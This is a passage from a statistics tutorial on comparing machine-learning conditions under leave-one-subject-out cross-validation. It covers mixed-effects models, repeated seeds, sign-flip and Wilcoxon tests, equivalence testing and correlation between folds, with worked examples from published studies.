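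A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap draws subjects and then recordings within each subject. Anglin found it more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when people had written a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when they had written only a few.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model splits each score into an average part and several random parts. Let $y_{ijc}$ be the score on recording $j$ of subject $i$ under condition $c$, where $c$ is 0 for the old condition and 1 for the new one:

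$$y_{ijc} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + u_i + v_i c + w_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijc}.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average change, which the researcher wants to know. The random intercept $u_i$ describes how easy subject $i$ is to predict, and the random condition effect $v_i$ is how much that subject's change differs from the average. The term $w_{ij}$ describes how easy the recording is to predict, and belongs in the model when both conditions use the same test recordings. The term $\varepsilon_{ijc}$ is the remaining noise.

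The analysis has three steps.

1. List every score in a table, with one row per recording and condition, labelled by subject and recording.
2. Fit the model, which estimates $\beta_1$ and the variance of each random part.
3. Divide the estimate of $\beta_1$ by its standard error, and compare the result with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom reflect the number of subjects. *DECoVaC* (2019), a method for comparing machine-learning experiments, uses two standard approximations for small samples, named after Satterthwaite and after Kenward and Roger.

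If every subject has $m$ recordings, the squared standard error of $\beta_1$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nm}.$$

More recordings shrink only the second term. Leaving out $v_i$ removes the first term, so the model treats recordings as independent in the comparison, even though it still has an intercept for every subject. In the running example with 33 disagreements, the model without $v_i$ gives $t = 4.75$ again. Including $v_i$ lowers $t$ to 2.79, the same value as in the per-subject t-test.

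A model copied from another setting can easily omit the term that lets the difference between conditions vary by subject. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares language models on exam questions grouped by field. Its statistical model has random terms for fields and questions, but none that lets the gap between two language models vary by field. A researcher who reused it with people in place of fields would be assuming that everyone gains equally. In lme4, a widely used R package, the missing term is written `(0 + condition | subject)`. *Do feelings matter?* (2014), a study of mood and productivity among software developers, uses a term of this form to give each participant a separate trend over time.

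With few subjects, the software may estimate a variance as exactly zero, which drops that term even from a correctly specified model. This happened to Mandujano Reyes in a simulation of right-or-wrong answers, where the fitted model showed no clustering although he had built it into the data. Checking the estimate of $\sigma_v^2$ before relying on the p-value is therefore worthwhile. He also notes that a linear model only approximates right-or-wrong scores, and suggests comparing it with a logistic version.

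Both the bootstrap and the mixed model start from finished predictions, so they leave out the variation from retraining. They estimate uncertainty about the k-fold test error, not the expected test error. Alve says this omission is why even his bootstrap over participants produced too many false positives.

Resampling the subjects before training, and retraining each time, introduces two problems. A subject drawn twice could be in both the training set and the test set. Holding out all copies of a subject together prevents this, but ten draws from ten subjects contain only about 6.5 different subjects on average, so the models would train on about 5.5 different subjects instead of nine.

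### Repeated training runs

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Results vary with the seed, so researchers often repeat training with several seeds. Ten seeds and ten subjects give 100 differences that come from only ten people.

To see what the extra runs contribute, suppose people's true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, and retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each person's difference, independently from run to run.

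| Analysis of ten subjects | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One run per subject | $\sqrt{(9+4)/10} = 1.14$ |
| Ten runs per subject, averaged within subjects | $\sqrt{(9+0.4)/10} = 0.97$ |
| Ten runs per subject, entered as 100 observations | $\sqrt{(9+4)/100} = 0.36$ |

The third figure is wrong, because the true standard error is still 0.97. Using the third figure with a mean gain of 2.7 points would give a $t$ above 7. Averaging over seeds removes most of the training noise, so each difference reflects the learning procedure more than the luck of one run. Here it gives the same precision as nearly 14 subjects with one run each. But no number of seeds can bring the standard error below $3/\sqrt{10} = 0.95$, because the ten subjects still differ from one another.

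*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares vision models with the brain responses of eight participants. It averages over seeds within each participant, then runs the paired t-test on the resulting eight values.

In the ultrasound study, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, error varied much more between patients than between training runs. Before any fine-tuning, the average error over the 18 patients was 16.12 mm. That average had a standard deviation of only 0.62 mm across five training runs, while the errors of individual patients had a standard deviation of 13.32 mm. The uncertainty from having only 18 patients is thus about $13.32/\sqrt{18} = 3.1$ mm, five times the variation between runs. Counting all 90 patient-run combinations as observations would have understated this uncertainty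 as about 1.4 mm.

The same study's fine-tuning runs show both sampling noise (from the choice of training patients) and optimisation noise (from the randomness of training). Five fine-tuned models' predictions for the same patient spanned 19.6 mm on average with two training patients, where both kinds of noise are present, and 5.7 mm with all 27, where only optimisation noise remains. Subtracting one figure from the other would not isolate the sampling noise, because optimisation noise may also be larger with two training patients. For its significance tests, the study averages the five models' errors within each patient.

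Seeds need a separate allowance when each one produces a single model that the researcher tests on everybody, because a lucky run then raises all the scores together. With $S$ seeds and $n$ people, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{both}}^2}{nS},$$

where the last term covers seeds that happen to suit particular people, plus any remaining noise. Testing more people does not reduce the first term, and adding seeds does not reduce the second. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies a model of this type to game-playing agents, with test maps in place of people.

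*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), on deepfake detection, adds the variance between three seeds, divided by three, to a bootstrap variance over participants. For the score of a single training condition, it uses a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 4.30. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) instead redraws participants and seeds together in each bootstrap round. It treats agreement between its five seeds only as a consistency check, because five pairs cannot give a Wilcoxon p-value below $2/2^5 = 0.0625$.

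Seeds can be the right unit if the claim is about training rather than people. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains language models with random rewards and runs its tests over seeds. It warns against the converse mistake of treating 200 test questions as 200 independent training runs.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, show how far seeds alone can move a result. They fine-tuned six large EEG-pretrained models on five tasks, starting from either the pretrained weights or random ones, with five seeds. Pretraining gave a positive mean gain in 23 of the 30 model-task pairs, but only 5 of those gains exceeded twice the standard deviation across seeds. One model's gain was −0.060 with one seed and +0.059 averaged over all five. The threshold is fairly strict, since with five seeds and their formula for the standard deviation it corresponds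 to $t = 4$ with 4 degrees of freedom, or $p \approx 0.016$. But ordinary 95% intervals over seeds lay above zero in only 7 pairs, so most of the positive gains were uncertain by that standard too.

These intervals measure different things on different tasks. On two of the five, each seed also drew a new split of the people, so the spread includes some variation between subjects. On the other three, the split stayed fixed. The study's one clear loss, a drop of 0.290 in AUC, persisted at three other learning rates, but it comes from a task with only four test subjects. Repeating the training shows that the loss is reproducible on those four people, but not whether it would occur in others.

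### Choosing a score for each subject

Reducing each subject to one number requires a score that is defined for every subject. AUC is undefined for a subject whose recordings all belong to one class, because there are no positive-negative pairs to rank. F1 can be undefined or misleading for these subjects. If a subject has no positive recordings, a single false alarm gives an F1 of 0, and perfect predictions give 0/0, which some software reports as 0. If a subject has only positive recordings, a model that always predicts positive gets an F1 of 1. Dropping such subjects reduces $n$ and changes the population that the result describes.

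In diagnosis, every subject has one class, so AUC is undefined in every LOSO fold. Datta and Miranda Soberanis give undefined folds as their reason for not making LOSO their main method. The problem also arises when labels vary within people but each person has few recordings. In *Privacy-Preserving Empathy Detection in Video Interactions*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran LOSO on 122 recordings of 42 people, with up to three recordings per person. If the two labels were equally common and randomly distributed, a quarter of the people with three recordings would have only one class.

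Hasan and colleagues pooled the predictions from all folds and computed each score once. They gave no standard deviations for the LOSO results, arguing that LOSO involves no randomness. But the 42 people are a sample, and another 42 would give different scores, even though there is only one way to leave out each person in turn. Pooling yields no per-subject differences for a t-test, so the cluster bootstrap is a natural way to estimate this uncertainty.

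Pooling can also bias the AUC, because it ranks predictions from different models against each other. Suppose five of ten people are patients, and a model has learned nothing and predicts the share of patients in its training data. When a patient is held out, four of the other nine people are patients, so the prediction is 0.44. When a healthy person is held out, it is 0.56. Every patient ranks below every healthy person, so the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

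Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found the same effect in ordinary models trained on random data, where an unbiased AUC would be 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23 and random forests 0.48. The bias therefore need not cancel when a researcher compares two algorithms, and it favours the one whose predictions stay further from the training average. They correct it by removing from each training set one randomly chosen case with the opposite label to the held-out case, which keeps the balance of labels constant. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes another solution, in which the researcher holds out one positive and one negative case at a time and compares only predictions from the same model.

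Even where F1 is defined, it depends on how common the positive class is. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, repeatedly divided the people in a data set of facial movements into three folds. For nine of the twelve movements, F1 varied about twice as much as AUC, or more. For the rarest movement, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 across folds, while AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. The mix of classes can differ even more between individual subjects than between folds, which would add noise to per-subject differences in F1.

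If people supply unequal numbers of recordings, averaging over people and averaging over recordings can give differences with opposite signs. Suppose nine people with 100 recordings each gain 1 point, and a tenth with 1,100 recordings loses 4. The average over people is a gain of 0.5 points and the average over recordings is a loss of 1.75, so a researcher who picks between the two after seeing the results can choose the sign of the effect.

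Alve's task was to tell patients with depression from healthy people, using 788 week-long windows of wrist movement recorded from 55 people. The AUC was 0.830 when each window counted as one observation and 0.928 when each person's predictions were averaged into one. The second figure weights people equally and also benefits from averaging out noise between one person's windows.

The per-subject t-test gives equal weight to a person with ten recordings and a person with 1,000, although the first person's difference is much noisier. If the subjects are independent and share the same expected gain, $s^2/n$ is still an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean, so equal weighting mainly reduces power. A mixed-effects model gives noisier differences less weight. If true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and the differences between one person's recordings have a standard deviation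 of 30, the variances for these two people are $9 + 900/10 = 99$ and $9 + 900/1000 = 9.9$. The model therefore gives the second person ten times as much weight as the first, while pooling all recordings gives that person a hundred times as much. If patients who tire early supply fewer recordings and also gain less, both the model and pooling overstate the average patient's gain.

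## What a small number of subjects does to the test

If the folds are independent, a small number of subjects does not by itself make the paired t-test invalid. William Gosset designed the test for small samples, and when the differences are normally distributed, its false positive rate is 5% for any number of subjects from two up. De Winter (2013) checked this in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* by drawing 100,000 samples each of two, three and five values from a normal distribution with mean zero. Between 4.9% and 5.0% of the samples gave a significant result.

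Small studies lack power. In the same simulations, samples of five gave a significant result 40% of the time when the true mean was one standard deviation from zero, and 91% of the time when it was two. The table shows how power changes with the number of subjects. Means are in standard deviations of the per-subject differences, and the last column is for a test explained below.

| Subjects | Critical t | Smallest observed mean that is significant | True mean detected with 80% power | Smallest two-sided p from a sign-flip test |
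|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.0020 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.0000019 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.0000000019 |

The smallest significant mean is the critical t value divided by $\sqrt n$. A common approximation for the detectable mean is $(1.96+0.84)/\sqrt n$. It works well for 30 subjects, where it gives 0.51, but for five subjects it gives 1.25 instead of 1.68. The approximation is too low there because it ignores the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from five values.

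In the running example, the differences have a standard deviation of 3.06 points. With that spread, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 5 points with five subjects, 3 points with ten, 2 with twenty and 1.6 with thirty. Halving the spread would help roughly as much as quadrupling the number of subjects, which is why pairing matters so much in small studies. De Winter found that a paired test on three subjects could exceed 80% power for an effect of two standard deviations of the scores if the correlation between subjects' two scores was above 0.8.

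### The sign-flip test

The p-value of a t-test comes from a theoretical distribution. In a sign-flip permutation test, the researcher builds the distribution from the data. If the two conditions are interchangeable, swapping their labels for one subject only reverses the sign of that subject's difference, so a difference of +6 was as likely as one of −6.

1. Compute the mean of the observed differences.
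2. Keep the sizes of the differences, but give them every possible pattern of plus and minus signs, and compute the mean for each pattern.
3. Find the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. This share is the two-sided p-value.

Ten subjects have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sign patterns. In the running example, subject 7's difference is zero and has no sign to flip, which leaves $2^9 = 512$ distinct patterns. The sizes of the other nine differences add up to 33, and the observed total is 27 because the two negative differences have sizes 2 and 1. A pattern reaches 27 or more only if the sizes of its negative differences add up to at most 3. The sizes are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so there are eight ways to do this: no minus signs, a minus on either 1, on both 1s, on the 2, on the 3, or on the 2 and either 1. The same eight patterns with every sign reversed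 give −27 or less. The p-value is therefore $16/512 = 0.031$, compared with 0.02 from the t-test.

Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, stress that the p-values of permutation tests are discrete and have a minimum. The most extreme result is that every difference has the same sign. This pattern and its mirror image are two of the $2^n$ possible sign patterns for $n$ subjects, so the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^n$. With five subjects the minimum is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, however large and consistent the gains are. Significance at that level requires at least six subjects, for which the minimum is 0.031. Extra recordings from the same subjects do not lower the minimum. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that if the data come in blocks that have to be flipped as a whole, the number of patterns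 depends on the number of blocks, which here are the subjects.

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the smallest possible p-value further. *GraphNetz* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing neural networks that process graphs, gives an example with five training runs per network. Comparing four networks in pairs takes six tests, so the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.0625 to $6 \times 0.0625 = 0.375$.

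The floor on the p-value is a practical problem in studies of brain recordings, which can have very few subjects. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, used data from four people watching television and films, so a sign-flip test over people could not give a p-value below 0.125. They instead compared methods by their variation across training seeds and by resampling 1,000 brain regions. Neither check measures how much a gain would vary between people. A further experiment is more relevant to that question. They adapted a model on three of the subjects and tested it on the fourth, where it kept 97% of the improvement, though that is a result for one person.

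With 20 subjects there are more than a million patterns, so researchers usually draw a random sample. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 draws and adds one to both the number of extreme patterns and the total, because the observed pattern is one of the possibilities. Without this correction, the p-value could be exactly zero.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

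The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works in the same way but replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks.

1. Drop any differences of zero.
2. Rank the rest by size, ignoring their signs, and give tied differences the average of the ranks they share.
3. Add up the ranks of the negative differences.
4. Find the share of sign patterns that give a rank sum at least as extreme, in either direction.

In the running example, the two differences of size 1 share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The 2 gets rank 3, the 3 rank 4, and so on up to rank 9 for the 7. The negative differences, −2 and −1, have ranks 3 and 1.5, which sum to 4.5 out of a possible 45. Eight sign patterns give 4.5 or less and eight give 40.5 or more, so the p-value is again $16/512 = 0.031$. Some software uses a normal approximation when there are ties, which gives 0.033, or 0.038 with the usual continuity correction.

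Dropping zero differences raises the smallest possible p-value. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) compares compression algorithms on ten sets of strings and reports $p = 0.0020$, or $2/2^{10}$, where its own method won on all ten. Against another algorithm, the method tied on one set and won on the other nine, and the p-value was 0.0039, or $2/2^9$. Against a third, the method tied on one set and lost on one by the second-smallest margin, which gave 0.0117.

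The effect on a paper's conclusions can be larger when there are fewer pairs. In *Siam-ALS*, Rahman, Muzahid and colleagues (2026) compared a network for detecting the motor neurone disease ALS with seven other models on four folds, each containing a different group of people. The t-test gave p-values between 0.014 and 0.023 for four of the comparisons, while the Wilcoxon test gave 0.125 for each of those four. Rahman and colleagues point out that this is the lowest value the Wilcoxon test can produce with four pairs. The t-test has no such minimum because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which four values are too few to check. None of the t-test results remained significant after they corrected for seven comparisons, and they call the advantage "suggestive rather than conclusive".

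The sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests both require each difference to come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. The distributions need not be normal, and their spreads can differ, which is useful if some subjects have fewer recordings and therefore noisier differences. Holt and Sullivan think researchers overuse rank-based tests, since tests on the measured values may be more powerful. Ranks have an advantage when a few differences are extreme.

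Neither the Wilcoxon test nor the sign-flip test removes dependence between folds. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) classify both the Wilcoxon test and the paired t-test as methods that assume independent folds. Flipping the sign of each subject's paired difference separately makes the same assumption.

### Skewed differences and outliers

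Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that averages 97% can do far worse than average on one person but at most 3 points better. Rahman and colleagues also ran LOSO over their six patients and calculated the model's AUC for each. Five of the AUCs were between 0.981 and 0.996. The sixth was 0.954, which they attribute to a shorter, noisier eye-tracking calibration. Leaving out that patient cuts the standard deviation from 0.015 to 0.006.

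The paired t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, but the scores themselves don't have to be. If the two conditions are interchangeable, the differences are symmetric however skewed the scores are. An occasional extreme difference in either direction then mostly reduces power, and the false positive rate tends to be below 5%.

To see how an outlier costs power, change one value in the running example and let subject 5 gain 27 points instead of 7. The evidence for an improvement has not become weaker, and the mean gain rises from 2.7 to 4.7 points. But the standard deviation rises from 3.06 to 8.27, so

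$$t = \frac{4.7}{8.27/\sqrt{10}} = 1.80,$$

and the p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.11. If subject 5's gain grew without limit, $t$ would approach 1. Both the sign-flip and Wilcoxon p-values stay at 0.031, because this was already the largest difference and its sign is positive in all eight patterns that reach the observed total.

An outlier can also be a large loss. If subject 5's gain is restored to 7 points, but the new model fails on subject 9, who loses 30 points instead of 1, the mean is −0.2 points and $t$ is −0.06, although seven of the ten subjects still improve. The Wilcoxon test gives $p \approx 0.20$, with the ranks still leaning towards an improvement. The tests differ because the mean reflects the size of the failure, while the ranks mostly reflect how many people gain. For a medical device, one failure in ten may matter more than seven small gains. Dropping subject 9 would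 restore a significant result, so researchers need to set any exclusion rule before seeing the scores. Rahman and colleagues report their average both with and without the weak patient, so readers can judge that patient's effect.

The tests can give far too many false positives when the differences are skewed. De Winter simulated samples from a strongly skewed distribution with mean zero. The one-sample t-test, which is the same calculation as a paired t-test on the differences, gave false positives 15.3% of the time with three observations and still 13.9% with fifteen.

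For example, suppose that nine in ten people gain about 1 point from the new model and one in ten loses 9, so the true mean difference is zero. A sample of ten people has a $0.9^{10} = 35\%$ chance of including nobody who loses, in which case the t-test, the sign-flip test and the Wilcoxon test all show a significant improvement. With 30 people, that chance falls to 4%, but the Wilcoxon test still shows a significant improvement if up to four of them lose 9 points, which happens about 82% of the time. Rejecting symmetry around zero is correct here, but a researcher who reads the result as a gain in average performance would be wrong.

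Simulations with less extreme data are more reassuring. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested methods for comparing AI systems on 15 to 100 test items, with scores that were binary, continuous between 0 and 1, or on a five-point scale. He recommends the Wilcoxon test for paired non-binary scores. He warns against bootstrap confidence intervals below 100 items because nearly all the versions he tried produced intervals that were too narrow. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the ten-subject example, though he says this cut-off is only loosely based on the simulations.

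### Why significant gains tend to be too large

In a small study, only a large observed effect can be significant. With ten subjects and a standard deviation of 3.06 points, the observed mean gain has to be at least 2.2 points. If the true gain is 1 point, any significant improvement found in such a study is more than twice the true gain.

For a fuller calculation, let the true mean gain be 1.5 points and the standard deviation 3, with normal, independent differences. The observed mean $\bar d$ then varies around 1.5 with standard deviation $3/\sqrt n$, and is significant if it exceeds the critical t value times $s/\sqrt n$. Averaging $\bar d$ over the significant gains alone, and allowing for the variation in $s$, gives these results:

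| Subjects | Power | Average gain in significant studies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | about 3.2 points |
| 10 | 29% | 2.5 points |
| 30 | 75% | 1.7 points |

The average gain over all studies is 1.5 points in every row. The exaggeration comes from selecting the studies with significant results, as journals and readers tend to do. The running example's gain of 2.7 points is close to the typical estimate from a significant study of ten people if the true gain were 1.5. This does not show that the true gain is 1.5, but someone planning a follow-up study would be unwise to assume 2.7.

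Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real. De Winter considers a field in which half of the tested effects exist. With a power of 9.5%, true positives make up 4.7% of all tests and false positives 2.5%, so only 65% of the significant results reflect a real effect. That share is 95% with power near 100%, and it would be about 85% at the 29% power in the table. These figures all assume that half of the tested effects exist, but researchers rarely know the actual proportion.

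### When the difference is not significant

In the same set-up, a study of ten people misses a true gain of 1.5 points 71% of the time, so a p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence that performance did not change. The confidence interval shows which changes remain plausible. Rahman and colleagues describe several of their models as "statistically indistinguishable". One of the non-significant comparisons was with a model that averages separate predictions from EEG and eye movements. The mean difference in AUC was 0.010, the largest of the seven ($t = 2.98$, $p = 0.059$). The 95% interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.021, so it includes both zero and an advantage twice as large as the one observed.

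To support a claim that performance stayed the same, a researcher has to say how large a change would matter and then show that the true change is smaller. The two one-sided tests procedure does this.

1. Before seeing the scores, choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true mean is above $-\Delta$, using $t_1 = (\bar d + \Delta)/(s/\sqrt n)$.
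3. Test whether it is below $+\Delta$, using $t_2 = (\bar d - \Delta)/(s/\sqrt n)$.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests are significant at the one-sided 0.05 level. With ten subjects, this means $t_1 > 1.83$ and $t_2 < -1.83$.

The result is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

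Suppose every difference in the running example were 2.5 points lower. The mean would be 0.2 points, the standard error would still be 0.97, and the ordinary t-test would give $p = 0.84$. With a margin of 1 point, $t_1 = 1.24$ and $t_2 = -0.83$, so the researcher cannot claim equivalence despite the high p-value. With a margin of 2 points, $t_1 = 2.27$ and $t_2 = -1.86$, and both tests pass. The 90% interval, from −1.6 to 2.0 points, leads to the same conclusions. A researcher could always make the test pass by choosing the margin after seeing this interval.

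A result can also be both significant and equivalent. The original differences give a 90% interval from 0.9 to 4.5 points, so with a margin of 5 points the improvement is statistically significant but too small to matter. Whether 5 points is a sensible margin depends on the application, not on the data.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many subjects. With a standard deviation of 3.06 and a margin of 1 point, the test cannot show equivalence with fewer than 28 subjects, even if the observed mean difference is zero. If the true difference is zero, it takes about 80 subjects to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

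Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, had this problem with a non-inferiority test, which uses only the lower margin to check whether a new method is no more than $\Delta$ worse. They compared text classifiers computed by formula from an unchanged language model with classifiers trained by fine-tuning, using data sets in place of subjects and a margin of 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. On the 11 data sets they had used to develop the formula method, it passed against all three kinds of fine-tuning with 512 or more training examples. They had chosen the margin after seeing the results against two of the three, which weakens those two comparisons.

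On six new data sets, no comparison passed the test. Uddin and colleagues calculate that with six data sets, a method with an average difference of zero passes only if the standard deviation of the differences is below about 0.61 points. The observed standard deviations were between 0.80 and 2.01. In one comparison the new method was ahead by 0.53 points on average but still failed, because the 90% interval ran from −0.74 to 1.80. This failure does not show that the method is worse, whereas another comparison does, because its interval, from −1.96 to −0.64, is entirely below the margin.

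Equivalence and non-inferiority tests use the same standard error as the ordinary t-test. If correlation between folds makes that standard error too small, the confidence interval will be too narrow, and it becomes just as easy to wrongly conclude that performance stayed the same as to wrongly conclude that it changed.

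## Correlation between the scores of different held-out subjects

LOSO violates premise 4, that the folds are independent, because the subject held out of one fold is in the training set of every other fold. The paired differences for different subjects are therefore usually correlated. A positive correlation makes the standard error too small and raises the false positive rate above 5%, and the researcher cannot detect the correlation from the scores.

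### How the folds become linked

Any two training sets in LOSO share $n-2$ subjects, which is eight in the running example. If the eight people shared by the training sets for subjects 1 and 2 happen to suit the new condition better than the old one, both held-out subjects show larger differences than they would in most other samples of people. The other eight folds are affected in the same way.

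The folds are also linked because each test subject is in the training set of every other fold. Suppose subject 1 wore the headset loosely and the new condition works poorly with noisy signals. The new model then does poorly on subject 1, and subject 1's noisy recordings may also make the other nine models worse, so all ten differences fall. The correlation can also be negative. A subject with unusual signals may be hard to predict but still broaden the training data, so a low difference for that subject goes with higher differences for the others.

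Using the same data to train one model and test another can make their scores correlated even when the training sets do not overlap, as Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) point out in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. In two-fold cross-validation, the two training sets share no cases, but the scores are still correlated because each half of the data trains the model tested on the other half.

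Papers still describe such folds as independent. In the ALS study, Rahman and colleagues held out each of their six patients in turn and called the result "six independent test folds". The six test patients are different people, but each model trained on the other five, so any two models had four training patients in common. The study's paired t-tests used a different split, into four groups of people with two groups training each model, and those four scores are linked in the same way.

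### What correlation does to the t statistic

If the whole study were repeated many times with new subjects, each difference $d_i$ would have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the repetitions, and the differences of any two folds would have correlation $\rho$, and hence covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. The correlation is the same for every pair of folds because the subjects are numbered arbitrarily.

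The sum of the differences has a variance made up of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

The t-test estimates this variance by $s^2/n$. To find what $s^2$ estimates, write the sum of squared deviations as $\sum d_i^2 - n\bar d^2$. Its expected value is

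$$n(\sigma^2+\mu^2) - n\big(\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)+\mu^2\big) = n\sigma^2 - \sigma^2\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big] = (n-1)\,\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

and dividing by $n-1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A positive $\rho$ thus makes the mean vary more than it would with independent folds and shrinks the spread among the differences. Both effects make the standard error computed from $s$ too small. We can write $d_i = \mu + C + E_i$, where $C$ is a shift common to all the folds in a study, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and $E_i$ is particular to fold $i$. The shift moves the mean but leaves the gaps between subjects unchanged, so it does not affect $s$, which depends only on those gaps. For a claim about expected test error, the standard error should include the variation in $C$.

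The ratio of the true standard error to the one that the t-test typically uses is

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

If the differences are jointly normal and the true mean is zero, $t/f$ exactly follows the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so $t$ is too large by the factor $f$. With ten subjects and $\rho = 0.1$, $f = \sqrt{1.9/0.9} = 1.45$. The usual cut-off of 2.26 for $|t|$ is then equivalent to a cut-off of $2.26/1.45 = 1.56$ for $|t|/f$, which is exceeded by chance about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

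The true false positive rates of a nominal 5% test are as follows:

| ρ | 10 subjects | 20 subjects | 30 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 26% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 40% | 49% |

At a fixed $\rho$, adding subjects raises the test's false positive rate, because the t-test's standard error shrinks towards zero while the variance of the mean cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. In practice $\rho$ should fall as $n$ grows, since each person has less influence on a model trained on more people. If $\rho$ equals $1/n$, the false positive rate stays at roughly 15 to 17% however many subjects there are. The inflation disappears only if $\rho$ falls faster than $1/n$, and whether it does depends on how stable the learning procedure is.

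In the running example, $t$ was 2.79 with $p = 0.02$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the standard error should be 1.40 points instead of 0.97, which lowers $t$ to 1.92 and raises $p$ to about 0.09. The 95% interval then runs from −0.5 to 5.9 points, so the researcher can no longer claim an improvement. The corrected t-test of Nadeau and Bengio assumes this value of $\rho$ when there are ten folds.

A reader can also work backwards to find how much correlation a result would withstand. Let $q$ be the reported $t$ divided by its critical value. The result stays significant as long as

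$$\rho < \frac{q^2-1}{q^2+n-1}.$$

For the running example, $q = 2.79/2.26 = 1.23$, and the limit is about 0.05.

The factor $1+(n-1)\rho$ has the same form as the design effect for repeated recordings, with subjects in place of recordings. Averaging within each subject solved the problem for repeated recordings because the study still had many independent subjects. Averaging doesn't solve it for correlated subjects, because they all belong to a single cluster, the study, and averaging over them would leave one observation.

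### When the correlation is negative

A negative $\rho$ reverses both errors. The mean varies less than it would with independent folds and the spread among subjects is larger, so the t-test is too conservative. With ten subjects and $\rho = -0.05$, $f$ is 0.72 and the false positive rate is about 1%. The t-test overstates the standard error by 38%, so it will miss real improvements that a correct test would find. Because the variance of the mean cannot be negative, $\rho$ cannot be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten subjects.

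The following model is simple enough to work out exactly and shows how either sign can arise. Suppose $n$ people have true values that vary with variance 1, such as how tired they are, and two raters judge everyone. Each rating equals the true value plus an independent normal error with variance $\tau^2$. A very simple learning procedure predicts a new person's value as the average rating of the training subjects. The two conditions use the two raters, and the score is the squared distance from the true value. Both raters are equally accurate, so the true mean difference is zero. Assuming that the true values are also normal, the correlation between the differences of two leave-one-out folds is

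$$\rho = \frac{n-2}{(n-1)^2}\cdot\frac{(n-2)\tau^2-2n}{2n+\tau^2}.$$

For ten people, this gives −0.06 when $\tau^2 = 1$ and +0.11 when $\tau^2 = 6$. When the ratings are fairly accurate, the training averages lie close to the group's average. If the first rater's average is slightly higher than the other's, it does better on people above the group's average and worse on people below it. Deviations from a group's average sum to zero, so when one person's difference is positive, other people's differences tend to be negative.

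When the ratings are very noisy, both training averages may be far too high. The higher one then does worse on nearly everyone, so the differences rise or fall together. For $\tau^2 = 6$, the factor $f$ is 1.48 with ten people and approaches 1.73 as the number grows, even though $\rho$ shrinks towards zero. Adding subjects does not help here because the gap between the two conditions shrinks along with the noise.

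Real learning procedures are far more complicated, but the same opposing influences affect them, so the sign of $\rho$ has to be determined empirically. Most published simulations suggest that it is positive.

### Why one run cannot reveal the correlation

Researchers normally estimate a correlation from many pairs of values, but one run of LOSO gives only one value per fold, so each pair of folds supplies a single pair of values. Averaging the products $(d_i-\bar d)(d_j-\bar d)$ over all pairs of subjects does not solve this problem, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which forces the average to equal $-s^2/n$ whatever the true correlation is. In the running example the average is −0.93, as it would be for any ten differences with the same standard deviation.

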